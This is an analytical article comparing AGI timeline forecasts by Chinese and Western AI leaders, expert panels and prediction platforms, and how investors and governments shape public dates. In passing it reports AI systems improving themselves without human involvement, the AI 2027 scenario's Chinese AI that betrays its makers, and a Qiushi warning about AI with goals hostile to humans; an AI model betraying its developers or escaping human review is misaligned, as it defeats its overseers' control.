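Amodei and Hassabis discussed AGI in Davos in January 2026, the same month that Tang Jie, Yao Shunyu and Lin Junyang met at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The moderator in Davos was Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, she opened by reminding Amodei that a year earlier he had expected that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could do, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields.

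Amodei replied that this would not be "that far off". He said that models good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation of models, which then speeds up the one after. He thought that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, but that chips, their manufacture and model training would be harder to speed up. He could easily imagine the process taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

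Hassabis kept to his forecast of the year before, a 50 percent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He was more doubtful about the loop. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the result, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it. He also thought one or two ingredients might be missing, above all the ability to come up with a good question or theory.

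In Beijing the moderator didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so nobody had to defend a year. Some of the apparent Chinese reluctance to give dates must come from this, since speakers rarely volunteer a date unasked. The Davos exchange began with a date because Amodei had already given one.

The limits that Amodei listed also affect Chinese companies more. Chips are the part of his loop that AI can't easily speed up, and Lin and Liang say they lack chips. A Chinese founder who accepted Amodei's whole argument could reasonably give a later date for his own company.

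### The same missing piece, May 2026

In May 2026, within about three weeks of each other, three forecasters discussed how AGI might be reached. One was Liang, who told investors in the leaked meeting that continual learning was the obstacle and gave no date for overcoming it.

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis said AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, and that this estimate reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical route. A month earlier, he had listed continual learning among the unsolved problems. Hassabis and Liang therefore agreed on a large part of what was missing, but Liang, whose team had several promising ideas and no working method, was not confident enough to give a date.

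Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave probabilities for a milestone narrower than AGI, an AI system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the odds at roughly 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described it as a system that a person could tell to make a better version of itself, and that would do so "completely autonomously".

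Readers can do more with these figures than with a single year. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Clark thought that a system which had not appeared by then would still have a 43 percent chance of appearing during 2028:

(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.43

He also left a 40 percent chance that it would come after 2028 or never. No Chinese leader has published odds like these for AGI, although Lin estimated the probability that a Chinese company would overtake the American ones.

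Clark's and Liang's forecasts can't be compared in years, but they disagree about the order of developments. Liang expects self-improvement only after models can learn continually. Clark bases his case mainly on the rapid rise of benchmark scores, such as those for repairing software, and doesn't mention continual learning in his threshold. If the system Clark describes appears while models still stop learning at the end of training, Liang's order will be wrong.

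### Hassabis moves closer

In October 2026 Hassabis shortened his estimate again, to two or three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. He no longer runs DeepMind from day to day. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairman of DeepMind's board in a change announced in August, and he remains head of the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

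| Date of speaking | Stated horizon | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | 50 percent by the end of the decade | About 2030, at even odds | World Economic Forum |
| May 2026 | 4 years, or sooner | By 2030 | Axios |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 | Exame |

His latest date moved six years closer in ten months. How it changed in between is less certain than it looks in the table, because outlets disagree about his earlier figures, according to The Free Press Journal. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language in May to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

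Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua's forecast shows why predictions should be compared with others made at about the same time. In 2025 he expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, ten years later than the 2030 to 2035 range Hassabis gave in December 2025. Compared with Hassabis's October 2026 forecast, the gap would appear to be 12 to 16 years, although Zhang hadn't changed his mind. Even the ten-year gap compares different things, because Zhang's date is for AGI that includes physical and biological intelligence. For informational intelligence he gave 2029 or 2030, no later than the start of Hassabis's December 2025 range.

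Tang Jie is a better comparison for Hassabis on thresholds, because both men judge AGI by whether a system could discover relativity. In what Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, as The Free Press Journal describes it, developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Exame's version, the system gets knowledge up to 1901 and must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both versions closely resemble the standard that Tang set three months earlier, in his letter of July 2026.

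Hassabis and Tang use similar tests, but there is no gap to calculate between their dates either, because Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and Tang gives no year. Tang's definition is also broader, since it requires the sum of human intelligence, and one artificial Einstein would fall short of that. The comparison is still useful because a high threshold is sometimes a good reason for giving a late date or none, yet Hassabis sets a high threshold and gives one of the earliest dates on record.

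### Tang Jie and the automation of research, autumn 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Five days later Tang announced that Zhipu had the smallest version of such a loop running, but that full recursive self-improvement was still far off. The two statements are compatible and may describe the same stage.

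Clark was bolder, writing later that autumn that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, not 2028 as he had previously thought. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) traces the change partly to a new test, TasteVal, from P-Zero Research. The test gave AI systems eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compared their results with those of 24 human experts. By its measure, the "experimental research taste" of AI had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. The best model, Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

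Each task had at least two experts, so the human baseline for any one task may rest on very few people. The test also covers only running experiments and interpreting their results, not choosing which problem to work on, which Hassabis, speaking in Davos, called the hardest part.

People do that part in Zhipu's loop as well. In 凤凰网's *唐杰发文* (2026), Tang said that people still define the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. He found that the agent rarely got stuck on writing code. More often, it didn't know why something had become worse. It couldn't tell from a message that throughput had dropped by 20 percent which layer of the system was at fault or what to test next, and a full test took hours. His team therefore built small checks that the agent could run immediately. In one case, the agent traced a delay in moving stored data between parts of the system, and its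 repair cut the overhead from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent.

None of this meets Clark's definition, which requires a system that works with no human involved. Tang's "far off" and Clark's "2027" refer to roughly the same end point, so these two probably do disagree. The size of the disagreement is unknown because Tang didn't say how far off.

The companies' plans are closer together than their leaders' statements about dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zhipu's two-year investment in self-training systems and other long-term work ends four months later, in July 2028. Neither date is a forecast, but both companies plan to spend heavily on the same problem over the same period, so presumably both think it worth trying in that time.

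In late 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. He gave no year for superintelligence, just as Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave none for AGI when he called it inevitable. Xiao Lei of Zhipu gave the last Chinese date of the autumn, but it was for the race with foreign models, not for AGI.

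### Western forecasters who expect a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That puts it in the mid-2030s, close to the year by which Zhang Yaqin expects physical intelligence and to the earliest date given by Robin Li, who said AGI was at least ten years away.

In September 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Among the Chinese figures, Zhu Songchun's view is closest to LeCun's, although Zhu says his own institute already has a prototype of AGI.

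Hassabis has placed himself between LeCun and the strongest believers in scaling. In an interview on CMSWire, he disagreed that language models are a dead end and said the only debate in his mind was whether they are "a key component or the only component". Among the Chinese forecasters, these positions are called "scaling plus", which Liang and Zhang Yaqin hold, and "scaling suffices". Hassabis leaves the choice open and expects AGI by 2029, which is further evidence that believing pieces are missing doesn't by itself lead to a late date.

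Doubts about self-improvement also come from more than one country. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of an AI suddenly generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He was commenting on the Chinese researchers' five-level road map for self-improvement. The researchers themselves admit that the computing power needed could outweigh the gains.

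### Panels and prediction platforms

Chinese and Western lab leaders are a small group with a stake in the subject, so it helps to compare their dates with forecasts from people who don't run AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got a median date of 2050. Its superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, gave 2047. The survey set a high threshold, requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

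Both medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80 percent, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40 percent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This is rough, because the median answers to two questions can't strictly be multiplied. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave much earlier dates. In late July 2026 they expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the site had fallen from 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require skill with robots. They put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

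Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 is earlier than the Metaculus date for a general system. Zhang Yaqin has the longest dated forecast in the Chinese record, but even his latest date, 2045, is earlier than the median from an expert panel assembled by an American institute, although his definition also requires physical skills. He spoke a year before the panel, when its members would probably have given an even later date.

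### Dates, refusals and the subject of the forecast

| Period | Chinese forecaster | Western forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Robin Li: after May 2034 | Musk: by April 2026 | At least 8 years |
| July 2024 and January 2025 | Liang: 2026, 2029 or 2034 | Amodei: 2027–2028 | Ranges overlap; Liang gave no threshold |
| September 2025 | Zhang Peng: declined | Altman: superintelligence possible by 2030 | None to calculate |
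| 2025 | Zhang Yaqin: 2040–2045 | Hassabis: 2030–2035 | 10 years, but Zhang adds body and biology |
| May 2026 | Liang: none given | Hassabis: by 2030 | None to calculate |
| Autumn 2026 | Tang: self-improvement "far off" | Clark: possible in 2027 | Tang gave no year |

Li and Musk are the only pair whose dates still differ after allowing for their different thresholds, and theirs is also the oldest comparison. Where the Chinese date is later, the speaker runs an applications business or a university institute. The early Western dates come from current or recent heads of leading AI companies. The dates from Karpathy and the expert panel suggest that a speaker's position matters at least as much as nationality. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

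Western lab leaders are clearly more willing to give a date for AGI, sometimes with a probability. The questions they are asked explain only part of this difference, since Liang's investors asked about timing three times without getting a year. Amodei and Hassabis have also made a series of public forecasts, so interviewers ask them to confirm or revise the latest one, while most Chinese founders have no earlier forecast to revise.

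The subject of the forecasts has also been changing. In 2024, Musk and Li argued about when a machine would be as intelligent as a person. By 2026, Clark, Amodei and OpenAI were talking mostly about when AI would do AI research, a narrower milestone that could arrive on a different date. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a blog post replying to Clark, akiranin describes a long-held belief that AGI is inevitable, probably before 2030, but that recursive self-improvement might be impossible. Clark's 2027 date is therefore not directly comparable with Li's 2034.

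Chinese companies took up self-improvement in the same year. Tang and Wu both describe it as a route to their goal, and Zhipu and Alibaba have published early results. They have not published a year in which they expect AI to improve itself without human involvement.

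## Do public dates show what the forecasters believe?

Public dates show only roughly what the forecasters believe. Chinese founders have good commercial reasons to promise AGI soon, yet hardly any do, even when they are asking for money. They may have no firm expectation, or they may have one and prefer not to share it.

Investors, officials and foreign rivals all give a speaker reasons to give an earlier or later date than he otherwise would. He may state a date he doesn't believe, or he may come to believe the date that suits him. The second is harder to detect because he would give the same date in private. Either way, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence of what he believes than one that serves it.

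### Investors

An AI start-up spends heavily on research for years before it earns much, so its founder has reason to want investors to expect large returns soon. Zhipu is a good test of this because it has listed its shares and raised more money since.

One hundred days before Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, Zhang Peng doubted that AI would broadly match people by 2030. Sam Altman had just predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, so Zhang could have agreed with him without any downside.

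He made bolder claims about how to reach AGI. In another interview shortly before the listing, he described a model with hands and feet that acts on the world, learns from the result and modifies itself. Qian accepts in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that sceptics may call this pre-listing hype. But Zhipu's listing can't explain why academic researchers in China describe much the same design.

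Investors may reward a company for pursuing AGI even if it sets no date. Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* credits Zhipu's focus on human-level AI for the strength of its shares while other technology stocks fell. Zhipu had given no year for reaching that goal. Leaving out a date is also safer for the company, since nobody can show that it missed its goal.

In China, the term "AGI" is used to attract customers even without a forecast. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", an online guide with more than two million visitors. Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept among the guide's hundreds of documents. Much of the rest teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots, and some members use the site to advertise paid courses.

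Zhipu's dates for catching up with America look more like investor talk. In June 2026 Tang Jie predicted a Chinese model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 within the year. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) reports that the company was then considering a multi-billion-dollar share sale, after its shares had risen around 2,000 percent since January. Bloomberg analysts thought comparisons with Anthropic did not "stand up to scrutiny", because Anthropic has far more money.

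Tang's letter about AGI followed in July, just as the first lock-up expired. (A lock-up is a period in which early shareholders may not sell.) The next day, AI商业评论 described the letter as a message to the market, in which Tang ignored the share price and invited investors to value Zhipu by its chance of leading the AGI era. The timing fits that reading, but the expiry released only 5.76 percent of the shares and the price rose 13.35 percent that day, so Tang had no obvious emergency to respond to.

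Coverage of the letter also shows how a date can be attributed to a speaker who never gave one. OhmyNews' Korean article *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* has the subheading "two years left until AGI", but Tang's two years were the length of an investment plan.

Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors is harder to explain as salesmanship, because he promised them AGI without giving a year. He may not have needed to persuade them. The South China Morning Post reports that he supplied nearly half the money himself, which kept him in control of the company's direction. Within weeks DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) puts the target valuation at 480 billion yuan or above (roughly US$71 billion) before the new money, up from about US$50 billion in the first round. If investors were willing to pay that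 much more, the missing date had done little to deter them.

### The government

Official policy gives founders a reason to avoid predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic adoption that they can monitor and steer.

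On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology. According to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), the guidelines promote "AI Plus", a programme to put AI into factories, cars, phones and robots. They also say that officials should avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors, and could be held responsible for major losses from blind investment. An official who backed a start-up because its founder promised AGI by 2028 would therefore be taking a personal risk.

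Model makers also need the state's permission to operate. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before it could offer it to the public.

Xi Jinping set out the leadership's position in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Five specialists responded in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the Party treats firm human control as a precondition for everything else it wants from AI. She also notes Xi's first known warning of "loss of control" (失控) over AI specifically, but isn't sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term. The day before Xi's speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal used a wider idea of control that included preserving human judgement and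 power.

Two of the others, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, expect the change to have effects. Lu recalls that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks, and thinks it has moved up because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. None of the five mentions a timetable for AGI.

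Xi's speech could make founders more or less willing to say that advanced AI is close. He has made its dangers an acceptable subject, so saying so may now be easier. But a founder who names a near date also suggests to regulators that his next products may need restraining. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, noticed the careful language on stage and thought companies might benefit from aligning with it.

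Political caution seems to affect how people describe their work more than whether they mention AGI. Tang's letter discusses AGI at length, but OhmyNews reports that the letter also promises to build national law into the model's basic values, so that AI is loyal to the state's rules. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and found over 100 new network designs in two days. Qian reads this as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but says the institute avoided that term and described the work in the language of the state's adoption targets. She doubts the institute was hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

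### A foreign forecast in the Chinese press

Political pressure might also show up in Chinese coverage of a foreign forecast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It includes a Chinese company called DeepCent, Chinese spies who steal an American model, and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers.

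Researchers compared nine Chinese-language items about the AI 2027 scenario, all published in the first few days after its release: one article carried by two mainstream news sites, a discussion thread, two videos and five blog posts. The mainstream article removed everything about China but kept the dates, saying that AGI would arrive in July 2027 and that by December people would have only months left to control their future. One video was a 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with two of the people who wrote the scenario, and it ended before the part about a race with China.

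Some bloggers were less careful. One kept the rivalry, the theft and even Taiwan, but labelled it all science fiction. Another called China by the nickname "East Big" (东大).

The cuts affected the material on rivalry and politics but not the imminent arrival of AGI. This counts against the idea that a near date is itself taboo, but it is only one case. Nobody knows whether the mainstream article's author, an editor, the publisher or the authorities removed the Chinese material. Several of the nine items repeat the same mistake about the scenario's length, 76 pages instead of 71, so some writers probably copied from others and the nine are not independent decisions. Most had few readers, and censors may ignore posts that hardly anyone sees. Reporting an American's forecast is also safer than making one as the head of a Chinese company.

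The researchers suggested watching for more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter limits on discussion at home and an official message about China's own plans, which they would expect if Beijing came to treat AGI as a security priority. In April 2025 people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software.

### The advantage of a long race

ChinaTalk observes that Liang would benefit from a long race because his company is behind. If AGI arrived in 2028, when Liang expects China to still be short of chips, the companies with the most chips would probably build it first. A date in the mid-2030s would give China time to make its own chips.

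Qian extends this to Chinese AI generally. Companies short of computing power have an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive and robots, factories and data from the physical world matter more. China is strong in all three. She thinks the shortage, official priorities and real conviction have probably developed together. If so, the chip shortage could have helped shape a Chinese scientist's sincere belief that AGI is far off.

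But Chinese leaders are often frank about their weakness. Lin Junyang, for example, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Someone trying to make the race look open would probably have given a higher number.

Chinese AI companies also have a reason to be modest about their AGI forecasts, because the US controls exports of the chips they want. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and then use them as a reason to stay further ahead. A Chinese founder who announced AGI by 2028 would strengthen the case for tighter controls. There is no direct evidence that anyone has kept quiet for this reason.

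### The Believer and the Skeptic

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, covering four subjects, about whether China was racing to build AGI. It used the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who think AI will probably surpass humans in essentially all cognitive work within years, not decades, and that this justifies very large investment.

| Subject | Believer | Skeptic |
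|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | The Politburo called for 通用人工智能 in 2023. Liang has met Xi and the premier. | *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. One ministry listed it beside the metaverse and wanted data centres with 1,024 chips. |
| Laboratories | The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax name AGI as their goal. | Robin Li calls today's AI far from it, and 01.AI has retreated from building large models. |
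| Investors | The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years. | That is US$28 billion a year for the whole AI industry. No major start-up was worth more than US$3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. |
| Computing power | Alibaba will spend 380 billion yuan in three years. Export controls explain why Chinese clusters are small. | That is US$17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent US$77.8 billion in 2024. |

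The argument about chips comes closest to testing belief. The Believer thought Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get them. The Skeptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused clusters, so the companies lacked conviction. Lin's remarks in January 2026 suggest another explanation. He said his side used most of its chips to serve customers, and a company can believe in AGI and still need revenue this year.

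ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. It also criticised the question for treating China as one actor, when founders dream of AGI and officials prefer practical results. That September, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke agreed in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), writing that most influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step toward AGI.

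### Has anything changed since?

Investors have changed most. In mid-2026 Zhipu was briefly worth 1.27 trillion Hong Kong dollars (about US$160 billion), nearly 50 times as much as the most valuable start-up in the Skeptic's comparison. The Skeptic also doubted that Beijing wanted to pay for DeepSeek's path to AGI, but Fan and Li list the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among the company's new backers. State investment in DeepSeek doesn't prove that officials expect AGI, since the company's models would be worth owning even without it.

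The laboratories have become more ambitious, or at least more open about their ambitions. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) highlights an NBC News article that treated Alibaba's embrace of superintelligence as a challenge to the idea that China cares only about applications. After the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's economic focus meant Chinese laboratories weren't pursuing the frontier. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

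The evidence about policymakers is mixed. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages exploring paths toward 通用人工智能 and separately promotes general-purpose large models. Qian argues that this distinction makes the term's old translation, "general-purpose AI", harder to defend. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

In November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

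The terms officials use are, on their own, poor evidence of when they expect AGI. In September the Trump administration began saying "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The reply was a diplomatic courtesy and had nothing to do with when machines will surpass people.

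ChinaTalk's verdict therefore still looks right about the government, which has shown more interest in AGI and its risks but no sign of expecting it soon. The verdict is now badly out of date on investment. The laboratories clearly want AGI, but ChinaTalk's definition also requires expecting it within years, and most of their leaders have never said they expect it that soon.

### One meeting behind closed doors

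The leaked DeepSeek meeting comes closest to allowing a comparison of public and private statements. In 2024, Liang publicly gave two, five or ten years as possible timelines for AGI. In the meeting, he gave investors no timeline, although they asked for one. If he had been hiding an early date from the public, a closed meeting with investors would have been a natural place to mention it.

He was apparently candid about other things. ChinaTalk reports that he told investors DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", which a founder would not want published, and that the government wouldn't give the company any money if it failed. Since he spoke that openly, he probably left out a date because he didn't have one.

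But it is a weak check:

- **The text:** neither DeepSeek nor Bloomberg has verified the transcript, and its wording contains errors.
- **The audience:** investors are people a founder wants to impress. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, counted over a hundred institutions involved in the financing and was already describing a "legendary" four-hour meeting in June, a month before the transcript spread.
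- **The gap in time:** the two statements are 22 months apart, so Liang may simply have changed his mind.
- **The speaker:** Liang is unusual among Chinese founders, and his candour is no guide to what Tang or Eddie Wu would say in private.

Beliūnas (2026), a newsletter writer, advertised the transcript as containing an AGI roadmap "with dates attached", which seems to contradict the missing AGI date. He probably meant the years the Chinese text gives for steps toward AGI, which are 2025 for chain-of-thought reasoning and 2026 for agents.

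### Western leaders have interests too

All these doubts also apply to the American companies, whose leaders give more dates. Elon Musk was raising money for xAI when he made his two-year forecast. Demis Hassabis has admitted choosing urgent language so that governments would pay attention.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe American companies using the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. That argument depends on a near date, because a few years of regulation would hardly decide who built AGI first if it were 30 years away.

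The proposals in Dario Amodei's essay on pacing partly serve his own interests and partly go against them. He wants AI companies to slow down, which someone who only wanted to excite investors would be unlikely to request. But he would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, and he wants to keep that lead as large as possible, partly through measures that would hurt his Chinese competitors. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

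Hassabis's forecast is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. He shortened it to two or three years after he stopped running DeepMind day to day, when he had less need to promote the company. He still gains from optimism about AI, though, because he leads Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs.

How much a date reveals depends on how often people who don't believe it would give it anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of American lab leaders who expect AGI soon would say so in public, and that 40 percent of those who don't would say so too, because it helps them raise money. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that a leader who names a near date believes it at about two in three:

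0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose that in China 90 percent of the leaders who expect AGI soon would give no date, along with 95 percent of those who don't. The chance that a silent leader expects AGI soon barely moves from one in two:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.49

If the Chinese figures are similar, the silence of Tang, Wu and Yang Zhilin shows almost nothing about when they expect AGI. Zhang Peng's doubt about 2030 is more informative because he expressed it when he was about to sell shares.
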